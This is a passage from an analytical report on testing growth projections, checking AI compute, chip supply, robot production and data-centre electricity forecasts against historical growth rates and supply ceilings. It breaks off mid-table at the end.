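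Whole companies are much closer to the limit than single training runs. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, their combined share would double in about two and a half years and reach 100% after 5.6 years.

Other estimates of the stock's growth rate change that date considerably. Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022, which would put the limit 8.4 years away. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. If the stock slowed to that rate, the two companies would reach 100% in 3.4 years. The starting share is also uncertain, because nobody knows exactly how many of the chips sold are running.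 The operational stock at the end of 2025 was between 12 and 16 million H100-equivalents, depending on installation delays. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) launched a running set of estimates for five leading developers, which an analyst can use to replace the 2025 shares as better data appear.

Once a company or training run reaches its maximum share of the stock, it can keep growing, but only as fast as the stock does. In its 2026 analysis, Epoch AI calculated that sustaining fourfold growth from that point would require more than doubling capital spending every year, which it considered feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. It did not expect progress to stop, because even constant spending would keep adding chips for years.

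### Testing electricity forecasts against chip supply

New data centres need chips as well as power, so chip supply can serve as a ceiling for electricity forecasts. London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) applies this check to the United States. The Southern Environmental Law Center commissioned the report. According to the American Public Power Association, the law center has voiced concerns about the environmental impact of data centres.

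The consultancy added up forecasts from grid operators, utilities and planning bodies that cover 77% of the US power market, taking the low case where a forecaster gave several. In these forecasts, data-centre demand grows by 57 GW over the six years from 2025 to 2030, to 65 GW. The consultancy then estimated how much power demand each new AI chip creates, including cooling, storage and networking, at just over 1,500 watts in 2025. This rises about 3% a year because newer chips pack transistors more densely and draw more power. On these assumptions, the forecast growth would require an average of 5.8 million new chips a year.

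To estimate supply, London Economics International started from the 3.85 million data-centre chips that Nvidia, AMD and Intel shipped in 2023. It assumed growth of 19% in 2024, 11% in 2025, 10% a year from 2026 to 2028 and 7.6% a year after that, an average of 10.7%. World output would then reach 7.9 million chips in 2030, and the chips made from 2025 to 2030 could support 63 GW of new demand. Meeting the US forecasts would take 90% of that supply, although the US accounts for slightly less than half of world chip demand. London Economics International called this unrealistic and concluded that developers were requesting more grid connections than they planned to use.

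CIO Dive's article on the study included a supportive statement from the Southern Environmental Law Center but no response from utilities or chipmakers. It also cited Astrid Atkinson, who runs the grid software company Camus Energy, as saying that utilities receive five to ten times more connection requests than there will be data centres. Her observation doesn't rely on the chip calculation, and it also supports the claim that forecasts are too high.

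The chip calculation has a serious weakness because its growth rates come mostly from forecasts for the whole semiconductor industry, and AI chips have been growing much faster. Epoch AI cites figures showing that Nvidia's shipments of data-centre chips rose 42% in 2023, and reports that its revenue from computing products rose from $38.9 billion to $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. Higher prices may explain some of that revenue increase, but it is hard to reconcile with 19% growth in the number of chips.

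The starting value is also too low, because it omits chips that Google and Amazon design. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate. That is a yearly pace of 3.2 million, compared with 5.6 million AI chips for the whole world in 2026 on London Economics International's path.

The table below keeps the consultancy's starting value and its 5.8 million chips a year but varies the growth in chip output. The last column assumes that forecasts for the missing 23% of the US market would be proportional to those for the other 77%.

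| Yearly growth in chip output from 2023 | World output, 2025–2030 | Share that the US forecasts take | Share for the whole US market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7% on average (original path) | 39 million | 90% | 117% |
| 20% | 55 million | 63% | 82% |
| 30% | 83 million | 42% | 54% |
| 50% | 180 million | 19% | 25% |

At 30% annual growth, the low end of the range Epoch AI used in 2024, the forecasts would require roughly the share of chips the United States already buys. The 90% finding therefore depends on applying an entire industry's growth rate to its fastest-growing product.

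Estimates of the power that AI chips need support the same conclusion. Epoch AI calculated that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would require about 30 GW, including overheads. The stock's computing power tripled during that year, so even if the new chips were twice as efficient as the old ones, they would need about 15 GW, half of the total. London Economics International's supply path allows less than 8 GW for 2025. Different allowances for overheads may explain part of the gap. Accounting for replacements would also narrow it, because some new chips replace old ones in existing data centres and add little demand.

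### How supply ceilings move

Power supply grows faster when buyers pay for it. In 2024, Epoch AI calculated that funding new gas power stations for all its chips would add only about 20% to a developer's hardware costs, though power would cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030. The United States had also built gas plants quickly before, adding a net 250 GW between 2000 and 2010. Epoch AI therefore considered power easier to expand than chip manufacturing, even though power was the tighter constraint. Its estimates still limited power supply to what utilities and analysts were forecasting. Such forecasts can change abruptly. Georgia Power, for example, said it would need 17 times more electricity than it had forecast 18 months earlier, because of new data centres and factories.

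Ceilings can also fall. Epoch AI put the cost of a gas plant without carbon capture at about $900 per kilowatt of capacity. London Economics International reports that by March 2025 the head of NextEra Energy, the largest US utility company, was quoting $2,400 and expected new gas plants to be available only in 2030 or later. At 1.7 kilowatts per H100, the higher price raises the cost of generating capacity for each chip from about $1,500 to $4,100. The chip itself costs about $30,000, so the delay is a bigger obstacle than the price.

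Greater efficiency raises a power-limited ceiling measured in FLOP but not one measured in gigawatts. Of the 24-fold saving in Epoch AI's 2024 power calculation, a factor of eight came from better chips and 8-bit arithmetic. If neither had improved, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would have needed about 45 GW, the very top of the range for available power, instead of 6 GW. A compute ceiling based on a power limit therefore needs recalculating whenever efficiency estimates change.

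Flexible demand raises the ceiling on a grid without new power stations. A grid has to meet demand in its busiest hours and has spare capacity for much of the rest of the year. Data centres that switch to their own generators in those hours, or move work to other regions, can connect to a grid that could not otherwise supply them. London Economics International lists flexibility among its reasons for expecting less growth in generating capacity. But flexibility also makes high forecasts for data centres easier to meet, because the existing grid can supply more of them. Flexibility is limited because emissions rules restrict backup diesel generators to a few hundred hours a year or fewer, and landlords of shared sites have little reason to cut use when their tenants pay the electricity bills.

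Supply ceilings can change, so a projection that exceeds one is infeasible only at the assumed rate of expansion. The analyst can also calculate how fast supply would have to grow to meet the projection. For the US forecasts to fit within half of the world's chip output from 2025 to 2030, output would have to grow by about 26% a year from 2023, or 32% if proportional forecasts were added for the missing part of the market. The analyst can then compare those rates with past growth, as with the original projection. A finding that a projection is infeasible is most reliable over a year or two, before new factories and power stations can open.

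## Deciding whether a growth rate is unprecedented

A growth rate of 14% a year is fast for some quantities and slow for others. To judge it, an analyst picks a reference series, which is a historical record of the same quantity or a similar one, and calculates how fast that series grew over every period of the same length as the projection's horizon. The implied growth rate is unprecedented relative to that series only if it is higher than all of those historical rates.

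### Matching the window to the horizon

For yearly values X₀ to X_n and a horizon of T years, the growth rate over the window that starts in year i is

g_i = (X_(i+T)/X_i)^(1/T) − 1

The formula for the implied growth rate also works on each T-year window of past data. A record with n yearly steps contains n − T + 1 such windows.

Suppose a quantity grew by 4%, 6%, 5%, 9%, 18%, 8%, 10%, 12%, 11% and 17% in ten successive years. These figures give six overlapping five-year windows.

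| Window | Average growth per year |
|---|---|
| Years 1–5 | 8.3% |
| Years 2–6 | 9.1% |
| Years 3–7 | 9.9% |
| Years 4–8 | 11.3% |
| Years 5–9 | 11.8% |
| Years 6–10 | 11.6% |

A projection that needs 14% growth a year for five years is unprecedented for this series. Growth was faster than that in two individual years, but it never averaged more than 11.8% over a five-year window.

Comparing a projected five-year average growth rate with the record for a single year is too lenient because an average can't exceed its own best year and usually falls well below it. Growth in a single year can also jump for temporary reasons. If a large site opens in January instead of December, its capacity counts toward the next year's growth, and if the estimate for one year is too low, growth in the following year looks too high. These effects mostly cancel out over five years.

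If yearly growth rates vary independently around a fixed mean, the standard deviation of five-year averages is 1/√5, or about 45%, of that of the yearly rates. World data-centre capacity grew by just under 9% a year over the twenty years to 2025, with a record year of 18.6%. Under that assumption, a model with a mean of 9% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points would typically produce a record year of about 18% in two decades, but a record five-year average of only 11% to 13%. Booms that last several years would raise the five-year record, so the five-year averages still need to be calculated from the actual data.

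According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, after growing faster in 2023. An analyst who used the 2023 rate as the reference rate would accept projections that need that one-year surge to continue for many years.

The opposite mistake is to compare a short projection with a long average. The twenty-year average for data-centre capacity includes slower years as well as the fastest five, so a five-year projection could exceed 9% a year without being unusual.

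Overlapping windows also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. In the invented series, the 18% jump in year 5 affects five of the six windows, and only two windows have no years in common. Twenty yearly steps give sixteen five-year windows, but only four that don't overlap. When the record is shorter than the projection's horizon, as it is for many AI series, the analyst has to use shorter windows. Growth rates reach higher extremes over shorter windows, so a projected rate that exceeds all of them is more clearly unprecedented. A projected rate within their range may still be unprecedented over the full horizon.

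### The quantity's own past

The most natural reference series is the quantity's own history, since it uses the same units and depends on many of the same suppliers. The analyst still has to decide which cases and years to include. In its 2024 analysis of training compute, Epoch AI calculated growth for several groups of models. It defined frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute when released.

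| Models | Period | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× |
| Notable models | 2010 to June 2020 | 3.2× |
| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× |
| Frontier models | 2010 to June 2020 | 6.9× |
| Frontier models, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× |
| Frontier models, with them | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3× |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× |
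| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× |

Whether growth of 6× a year would be unprecedented depends on which of these rates it is compared with, since it exceeds some and falls below others. In mid-2020, an analyst could have chosen a reference rate of 3.2× or 6.9× a year, which would lead to levels a hundredfold apart after six years. Including two DeepMind game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, lowers the rate since 2018 from 4.2× to 3.3× a year, because their exceptionally large training runs raise the starting point.

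The highest rate in the table, 9.5×, is the least suitable for testing projections of the largest models. Epoch AI attributes it to language models starting small and catching up with the rest of the field, which they did around 2020, so it doesn't apply to models that are already the largest. The growth of the top ten since 2020 is a better match for projections of the largest language models. Its 90% confidence interval ran from 3.1× to 7.3×, but more recent data support the central estimate. In November 2026, Epoch AI (2026) put growth in the training compute of frontier language models at 5× a year since 2020.

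The reference series also has to cover the same area as the projection. Epoch AI's 2024 study of the limits to scaling cites growth in North American data-centre capacity of about 20% a year from 2019 to 2023. In Dominion's service area in Northern Virginia, data-centre demand grew 24% a year from 2017 to 2023. Both averages exceed the highest growth recorded worldwide in any single year. A region can grow much faster than the world because the world total includes places where little is being built. Regional growth is therefore too lenient a standard for a world projection.

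### Mobile phones, solar power and genomes

A quantity's own past is less helpful when the record is short or conditions are about to change. The alternative is to compare its growth with that of other technologies. Epoch AI compared the growth of training compute with the peak growth of mobile phones, solar power and genome sequencing. The last column of the table below compounds each rate over its period.

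| Series | Period | Growth factor per year | Total multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phone adoption | 1980–1987 | 2× | 128× |
| Solar capacity installation | 2001–2010 | 1.5× | 38× |
| Human genome sequencing | 2008–2015 | 3.3× | about 4,300× |
| AI training compute, projected | 2024–2030 | 4× | about 4,100× |

The periods are seven to nine years long, reasonably close to the six-year projection. Training compute would grow faster than any of the three, although genome sequencing had a similar total increase over seven years.

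The quantities themselves are less alike. Phone adoption and solar installation are measured across whole markets, while training compute is measured for the largest single project in its field. The equivalent for solar power would be the size of the largest solar farm. Adding phones or solar panels also means manufacturing more of them, but training compute can rise because chips get faster or runs get longer. Genome sequencing is the closest match in this respect, because better machines can produce more data.

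The physical part of AI's growth is much less unusual. The power that the largest training runs need has grown about 2.1× a year, close to the rate for mobile phones. To judge whether companies can build data centres and power stations fast enough, an analyst should compare this rate with those of other physical technologies and treat chip improvements separately.

Whether a growth rate is unprecedented also depends on which kind of series it is compared with. Growth of 4× a year is faster than growth in phones, solar power and genome sequencing, but training compute had already grown at about that rate for fourteen years. Epoch AI based its conclusion about 2030 on supply constraints and did not treat the comparison with other technologies as evidence of a limit.

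### Using past demand shocks to project robot production

Reference classes, or groups of similar past cases, can also show how much growth speeds up when demand suddenly rises. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) looked at wars that forced manufacturers to expand. They measured the acceleration by dividing the growth factor of yearly production after each shock by the growth factor before it.

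| Case | Before | After | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0× | 4.65× | 4.7 |
| Small camera-guided drones, Ukraine war | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0× | 1.7× | 1.7 |

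Denain and Rivière took 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases and applied it to current robot production. Output of four-legged robots was about 81,000 in 2025 and was doubling every 10 months, which is a growth factor of 2.3 a year. Multiplying that factor by 1.4 to 2.2 gives doubling times of roughly 5 to 8 months. The range leaves out the largest and smallest accelerations in the table. Including synthetic rubber and drones would widen the result to between 3.5 and just over 8 months.

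The researchers were more cautious about humanoid robots, although output was doubling every six months. Manufacturers made only about 16,000 in 2025, mostly for research and marketing, and doubling that fast is easier to sustain from a few hundred units than from half a million. In their scenario of a demand shock at the end of 2027, the researchers therefore assumed that the doubling time would first lengthen to nine months. They applied the wartime accelerations from that point and projected production of 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

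Denain and Rivière then checked that result against factories and components. New factories take six to nine months to build in China when funding is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest components are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Existing output of the scarcest types would support only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if all of it went into robots. Allowing for expansion, they considered 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require unusually good luck. Factory and component limits therefore probably put the upper half of the range suggested by the historical cases out of reach, which growth rates alone could not have shown.

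### How energy researchers test climate scenarios

Energy researchers have the most experience with this kind of comparison, because scenarios that limit global warming require some technologies to expand greatly. *Future capacity growth of energy technologies* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2012) describes a general rule that Kramer and Haigh proposed in 2009. Under this rule, new energy technologies grow exponentially for about two decades, at roughly 26% a year, until they supply around 1% of the world's energy. Growth then becomes linear until the technology settles at its final market share. Growing at 26% a year multiplies a technology's output about tenfold in one decade and a hundredfold in two. A scenario fails this test if it keeps a technology growing at 26% a year long after it has passed 1% of the world's energy.

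Wilson and colleagues tested scenarios by comparing how far technologies grow with how long they take. They fitted a logistic function, an S-shaped curve, to the cumulative capacity that the world had installed of each technology:

y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − t₀)))

K is the level at which growth ends, b sets the steepness of the curve, and t₀ is the year when capacity passes half of K and yearly additions peak. The time from 10% to 90% of K is

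Δt = ln(81) / b

While capacity is still far below K, its logarithmic growth rate is b, so Δt can be converted into an early growth rate. Nuclear power worldwide had a Δt of 19 years, which corresponds to 26% a year. Cars had a Δt of 64 years, or about 7% a year.

The researchers fitted curves for eight technologies, including oil refineries, coal power, jet aircraft and compact fluorescent light bulbs, in the markets where each first spread. They divided K by the world's energy use at the time, because a larger energy system can accommodate more of any technology. Technologies that grew more took longer to do so. In the fitted relationship, each additional decade of Δt was associated with about 4.5 times as much growth.

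They then fitted the same curves to eight scenarios from MESSAGE, an energy model that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has used widely. In most cases, technologies in the scenarios took longer to reach a given size than they had in the past. Nuclear capacity in the scenarios grew from about 0.4 terawatts in 2000 to between 11 and 25 in 2100, far beyond any historical level, but took more than 85 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final size, which implies early growth of about 5% a year at most. Wilson (2010), in *Growth dynamics of energy technologies*, had argued that analysts should judge rate, duration and extent together, because a huge final level may require only moderate growth if there is enough time to reach it.

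The scenarios may be cautious because MESSAGE limits how fast each technology can grow, and its developers based those limits on historical trends. A scenario from such a model has already passed a version of the test. But when Wilson and colleagues repeated the exercise with REMIND, a model that makes rapid expansion more expensive without capping it, the results were broadly similar.

The researchers acknowledged that eight data points are a weak basis for a general relationship. They also found that the scenarios looked less cautious when compared only with past power stations. The method leaves out technologies that are still growing exponentially, as solar power was at the time and AI compute is today, because there is no sign yet of where their growth will level off.

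Odenweller, Ueckerdt and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Probabilistic feasibility space of scaling up green hydrogen supply* by measuring growth over fixed windows. They studied electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen from water. Electrolyser capacity was tiny, so its past growth was of little use as a reference, and they used wind and solar power instead. They calculated growth over every seven-year window from 1995 to 2010, when both were growing fastest.

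They expected world capacity of about 3.5 GW in 2023, while announced projects and European import plans added up to 254 GW by 2030, which implies growth of 85% a year for seven years. Worldwide, wind and solar had averaged 39% a year across the windows, with the middle half of the distribution between 31% and 47%. The European Union's target of 100 GW implied growth of 95% a year, compared with an average of 50% for wind and solar in Europe. In the researchers' simulations, growth like that of wind and solar fell well short of both levels by 2030.

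### Percentage growth and yearly additions

The same percentage growth becomes harder to achieve as a quantity gets larger. To keep growing at 30% a year, an industry has to add 30% more each year than it did the year before, and its suppliers of factories, equipment and trained workers have to do the same. A very small industry can double by building one factory, but a large one may first need several other industries to double their output.

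Höök and colleagues, cited by Wilson and colleagues, found the same tendency in historical data on coal, oil, gas, nuclear, biomass and hydropower, where growth rates were inversely proportional to output. If the growth rate is exactly k/X, where X is output and k is a constant, the industry adds X × k/X = k each year, so its percentage growth falls as output rises.

The growth rate of a share has to fall eventually because the share can't exceed 100%. The environmental news site Trellis reports that wind and solar's share of the world's electricity grew 15% a year from 2015 to 2020, and calculates that at this rate it would reach 45% in 2030 and 100% in 2033. At 15% a year, a share of 45% in 2030 wouldn't reach 100% until about 2036, but nobody expects growth to remain exponential until then.

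A projection can imply modest percentage growth and still require far more construction than ever before. Rapid growth from a small base may require little construction, so yearly additions need a separate test. Epoch AI cites estimates of 36 GW of data-centre capacity in North America at the end of 2023 and a planned 48 GW a year later. If capacity grew at the recent average of 20% in 2023, builders added about 6 GW that year. The plan for 2024 raised percentage growth from 20% to 33% but doubled the yearly addition to 12 GW.

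A record yearly addition is weak evidence on its own that growth is unprecedented, because a quantity growing at a constant percentage sets a new record every year. Calculating how fast the additions have to grow, or dividing them by the size of the existing system, is more informative.

Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues (2021), in *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power*, used the second approach. They measured the annual increase in wind or solar generation as a percentage of a country's total electricity supply. If that supply is 500 TWh, a 4 TWh increase in solar generation counts as 0.8%, whether solar output was previously 4 TWh or 40 TWh. They fitted S-shaped curves to identify countries where growth had stopped accelerating, and took the slope at each curve's steepest point as the maximum rate. The typical maximum was 0.8% of supply a year for onshore wind and 0.6% for solar.

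The Breakthrough Institute's *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?* compares climate scenarios with the growth of wind and solar power in the 60 largest electricity markets. Growth was fastest in small countries, reaching 2.6% of supply a year for wind in Ireland and 1.8% for solar in Chile. Among large countries, the highest rates were about 1.5% for wind, in the United Kingdom, and 1.1% for solar, in Japan. In at least half of the scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C or 2°C, wind or solar had to grow faster across the world or a whole region than it had in any large country. In about a quarter of the scenarios, solar had to grow worldwide by more than 3.3% of supply a year, three times Japan's maximum.

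This is nearly the opposite of what Wilson and colleagues found, but they compared the size and duration of a technology's entire expansion, while Cherp and colleagues looked at its fastest phase relative to the electricity system. The two studies also used different technologies and scenarios. Van Sluisveld (2015), in *Comparing future patterns of energy system change in 2 °C scenarios*, had warned that studies of this kind use such varied methods and data that their conclusions are hard to compare.

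Part of the disagreement is over whether countries that adopt a technology later adopt it faster. Wilson notes that car ownership took over a century to go from 10% to 90% of its estimated final level in the United States but less than 20 years in Japan, though Japan's final level was much lower. If later markets generally grow faster, early national records understate what is possible. Cherp and his co-authors found no such pattern for wind and solar. They suggest that late adopters benefit from cheaper technology but tend to have less favourable economic and political conditions.

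Odenweller and colleagues point out a weakness in fitting curves whose final level is estimated from the data. A recession or a change in subsidies can slow growth for a few years, and the fitted curve may then level off as if the slowdown were permanent, which would make the estimated maximum too low.

The same scaling works for electricity demand. Data centres used about 70 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024, an increase equal to roughly 0.25% of world electricity use. Analysts can compare that share across countries and years much more easily than a growth rate of 17%, which depends heavily on the sector's initial size.

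### From unprecedented to infeasible

An analyst has to assume that fast growth would probably have happened already, if it were possible, to conclude that a projection is infeasible because nothing comparable has grown so fast. This assumption is reasonable when there are many comparable cases and people in some of them were trying to expand as fast as they could.

Researchers don't always distinguish between unprecedented growth and infeasible growth. In their abstract, Cherp and colleagues say only that matching the fastest national growth worldwide "may be challenging". The Breakthrough Institute article goes further, saying that climate scenarios overestimate the feasible rates of expansion. In a statement from Chalmers University of Technology, *Expansion of wind and solar power too slow to stop climate change*, Cherp says that there "may be natural limits" to the growth of wind and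 solar. The study provides good evidence that the required growth is unprecedented in large countries, but it does not identify what would prevent that growth.

There are usually few past cases to compare a projection with, and a projection that slightly exceeds a short record is not very surprising. If a new case comes from the same distribution as n earlier ones, the chance that it will exceed them all is 1/(n + 1). That is 20% for the four separate five-year windows in a twenty-year record, 11% for eight technologies, and below 2% for 60 countries, though countries that buy the same equipment in the same decade are not really independent. A projection far above the record is much more surprising, because the formula gives the chance of any new record, and a rate three times the old maximum is far less likely than one just above it.

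Another objection is that analysts can choose precedents that fit their expectations, such as power stations if they expect slow growth or smartphones if they expect fast growth. Odenweller and colleagues deliberately selected two of the most successful energy technologies. That makes sense for testing feasibility, because failed technologies provide little evidence of how fast a successful one can grow. It would be a mistake in a forecast, where the chance of failure matters. Analysts can best guard against convenient choices by selecting the reference series before calculating the implied growth rate and reporting the result for more than one series.

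Critics can also argue that past growth reflects what people wanted rather than what they could have built. Odenweller and colleagues accept this for technologies that depend on subsidies, whose growth largely reflects government support. Writing for the climate news site Carbon Brief, they call doubling capacity every year "unprecedented for energy technologies", which leaves open whether other industries have done it. They therefore ran a second set of simulations based on wartime aircraft and ships, French nuclear power, Chinese high-speed rail and internet hosts. With growth rates like these, hydrogen could quickly overcome its shortage of supply and meet targets that were out of reach in the first set of simulations.

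A precedent is only relevant if the projection assumes similar conditions. A scenario based on current policies cannot rely on growth that required governments to take control of industry. Wartime manufacturers also had advantages that are hard to repeat. American car makers, for example, converted existing factories to military production, which grew rapidly for several years and collapsed when the orders stopped. However, Denain and Rivière point out that demand for robots capable of most manual work could exceed any wartime demand in economic terms. We can't tell from historical growth rates whether AI companies' willingness to spend could also exceed it.

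For over a decade, training compute grew faster than any of Epoch AI's three comparison technologies did at their peak. Anyone who had treated the fastest growth of other technologies as a strict limit would have been wrong every year. The comparison would have worked better for the number of chips or the amount of power, which grew at rates that other industries had already achieved.

An unprecedented growth rate is therefore a reason to look for a specific obstacle, such as the supply of reducers in the case of robots. If there is no such obstacle, it still helps to calculate how much later growth at a rate with a precedent would reach the projected level. World electrolyser capacity would reach 254 GW in 2034 instead of 2030 if it grew at 47% a year, the upper end of the middle range for wind and solar, and in 2036 if it grew at the average of 39%. A delay of four to six years would ruin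 a plan that depends on hydrogen in 2030, but would matter much less to someone deciding whether to build a pipeline that will operate for forty years.

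## Testing data-centre electricity scenarios

Current projections of data-centre electricity use for 2030 imply growth of 14% to 73% a year. The lowest rates are for all the world's data centres and the highest are for AI alone.

The IEA published two world projections in 2026: Spencer and Singh's Base Case in April and the *World Energy Outlook* on 19 November. In the *Outlook*'s central scenario, which the IEA describes in *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026), data centres use about 1,000 TWh in 2030, according to Asianet Newsable. Tom's Hardware reports in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* that capacity in the *Outlook* is 120 GW now, with another 120 GW to come by 2030.

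*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, by Smith, Hubbard and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (2026), estimates that US data centres used 192 TWh in 2024 and will use 649 TWh in 2030. The laboratory models electricity use from shipments of servers and chips.

Two older projections cover AI alone. RAND, an American research organisation, estimated in its newsletter *Policy Currents* (2025) that AI data centres could need 68 GW in 2027 and 327 GW in 2030. In August 2025, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI projected that US demand from AI would rise from 5 GW to more than 50 GW by 2030, according to S&P Global.

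| Projection | Starting value | End point | Horizon | Implied growth per year | Reference rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, IEA, April 2026 | 485 TWh (2025) | 950 TWh (2030) | 5 years | 14.4% | 12% (five years to 2024), 17% (2025) |
| World, IEA, November 2026 | 485 TWh (2025) | 1,000 TWh (2030) | 5 years | 15.6% | 12% (five years to 2024), 17% (2025) |
| World capacity, IEA, November 2026 | 120 GW (2026) | 240 GW (2030) | 4 years | 18.9% | 9% (2005–2025), 17.7% (2025) |
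| United States, Smith and colleagues | 192 TWh (2024) | 649 TWh (2030) | 6 years | 22.5% | about 16% (2017–2023), 14% (2024) |
| World, AI-focused, IEA, April 2026 | 139–155 TWh (2025) | 465 TWh (2030) | 5 years | 25–27% | 50% (2025) |
| United States, AI only, EPRI and Epoch AI | 5 GW (2025) | 50 GW (2030) | 5 years | 58% | 50% (2025, world) |
| World, AI only, RAND | 21 GW (2025) | 327 GW (2030) | 5 years | 73% | 50% (2025) |

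### The world total

The IEA's April projection requires data-centre electricity use to grow 14.4% a year until 2030, slightly faster than the recent six-year average of 12.8% but slower than in 2025. Use rose 17% that year, while the world's total electricity demand grew 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. With Enerdata's higher estimate for 2025, the projection would not require growth to exceed the recent average.

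The yearly increase would also have to get larger. Data centres' electricity use grew by about 70 TWh in 2025. If it grew by 70 TWh every year, it would reach 835 TWh in 2030, a growth rate of 11.5% a year. To reach 950 TWh, it would have to grow by an average of 93 TWh a year, a third more than in 2025.

The IEA's other cases are further from the recent record. In the agency's 2025 edition, consumption triples between 2024 and 2030 in the Lift-Off Case, which implies growth of 20% a year. In the Headwinds Case it reaches only 670 TWh, according to Business Recorder, a Pakistani newspaper. That implies growth of 8.3% a year from the 2024 level, but only 6.7% a year from the higher 2025 level. A projection this far below the recent record needs an explanation as much as one far above it. The Headwinds Case assumes weaker investment and local delays, which explain its slower growth.

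The November figures are harder to test because press reports don't make the starting year clear. TRT Haber describes a doubling from today's level within four years. If "today" meant 2026, a doubling to 1,000 TWh would start from 500 TWh, only 3% above the 2025 figure. Growth that slow is unlikely after a year of 17% growth, so the doubling probably starts from 2025.

The same problem affects capacity, where it matters more. Going from 120 to 240 GW in four years takes growth of 18.9% a year, above the single-year record of 18.6%. Reaching 240 GW from the 114 GW that Spencer and Singh give for 2025 takes 16.0% a year over five years. The lower rate is more consistent with the 15.6% annual growth in electricity use in the same scenario. Even at that rate, builders would have to add about 25 GW a year, compared with 17 GW in 2025.

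### The United States

Berkeley Lab projects that growth in US data-centre electricity use will accelerate. Smith and colleagues calculate that data centres used 14% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023, and they project growth of 22% in 2025, 29% in 2026 and 21% a year after that. The 2025 figure is a projection because their shipment data covered only the first three quarters of that year.

For a longer record, they cite estimates from EPRI, Goldman Sachs and Boston Consulting Group, which broadly agree that use rose from 60–80 TWh around 2017 to 150–200 TWh in 2023. The two low figures imply growth of 16.5% a year, as do the two high ones. Pairing the lowest start with the highest end gives 22.2%, just short of the 22.5% the projection requires. If growth continued at 16.5% from 2024, the country's use would reach 480 TWh in 2030 and 649 TWh about two years later.

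Smith and colleagues also tested their assumptions by setting every uncertain input to its lowest value and then to its highest, which put data-centre electricity use in 2030 at 521 TWh and 843 TWh. Those totals imply growth of 18.1% and 28.0% a year, so even the lower rate is above the central estimate of growth from 2017 to 2023.

The largest uncertainty is how heavily AI servers are used when they answer users' requests rather than train models. Smith and colleagues assume that these servers will run at 20% of their computing capability on average in 2030, and that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power. Some industry experts told them that idle power could be as high as 50%, because operators keep servers ready to respond quickly. A hardware architect at a large chipmaker supported the original 20%. Raising both assumptions to 30% brings the 2030 figure to 782 TWh.

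Growth from 192 TWh in 2024 to 782 TWh implies a rate of 26.4% a year, which is probably too high. If idle servers draw more power than the model assumes, they did so in 2024 too, so the starting value should also rise. If the whole 2024 total were too low by the same percentage, the implied rate would still be 22.5%. AI servers made up a smaller share of the total in 2024, so the correct rate lies between 22.5% and 26.4%.

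The US projection is also hard to reconcile with the IEA's world total. Subtracting Berkeley Lab's figures from the IEA's leaves 223 TWh for the rest of the world in 2024 and 301 TWh in 2030, which is growth of 5.1% a year. That would be a sharp slowdown in countries where Spencer and Singh report growing project pipelines and new tax incentives.

The IEA's figure for the United States was much lower, at about 430 TWh in 2030 in its 2025 edition. Replacing it with 649 TWh would raise the world total from 950 to about 1,170 TWh and the implied growth rate from 14.4% to 19.2% a year. The world projection looks ordinary partly because its estimate for the United States, the largest market, is cautious.

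Berkeley Lab's figure may be too high for a different reason. Smith and colleagues had no data on where companies install chips designed for their own use, such as Google's, so they assumed all of them go to the United States. These chips were 27% of the accelerators (specialised AI chips) in their shipment data for 2024. With the low estimate of 521 TWh, other countries' use could grow 11.5% a year, much closer to past growth, without exceeding the IEA's total.

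Chip shipments grow at nearly the same rate in both models, so they don't explain the gap. In Smith and colleagues' model, yearly accelerator shipments rise from just over 7 million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030, or 18% a year. In Spencer and Singh's Base Case, worldwide shipments rise by a factor of 2.2 in five years, or 17% a year. The two models must differ mainly in the number of chips they start with, the power they assume for each chip or the share of chips they place in the United States.

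### AI-focused data centres

The world total combines two groups of data centres whose electricity use is growing at very different rates. The IEA reports that electricity use at AI-focused sites rose 50% in 2025 and projects that it will triple by 2030. Tripling in five years requires growth of about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate.

The 2025 split follows from two published figures. Spencer and Singh project that AI-focused sites will use 465 TWh in 2030, which leaves 485 TWh for conventional ones. Kauf's IEA slides, *Powering the Digital Economy* (2026), show conventional use rising by 40% from 2025 to 2030. Conventional sites would then have used about 346 TWh in 2025 and AI-focused ones 139 TWh. AI-focused use therefore grows 3.3-fold, or 27% a year. If it exactly tripled, it would start at 155 TWh and grow by 25% a year.

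Using 139 TWh, the two groups compare with 2025 as follows.

| Group | Use in 2025 | Growth in 2025 | Use in 2030 | Implied growth per year |
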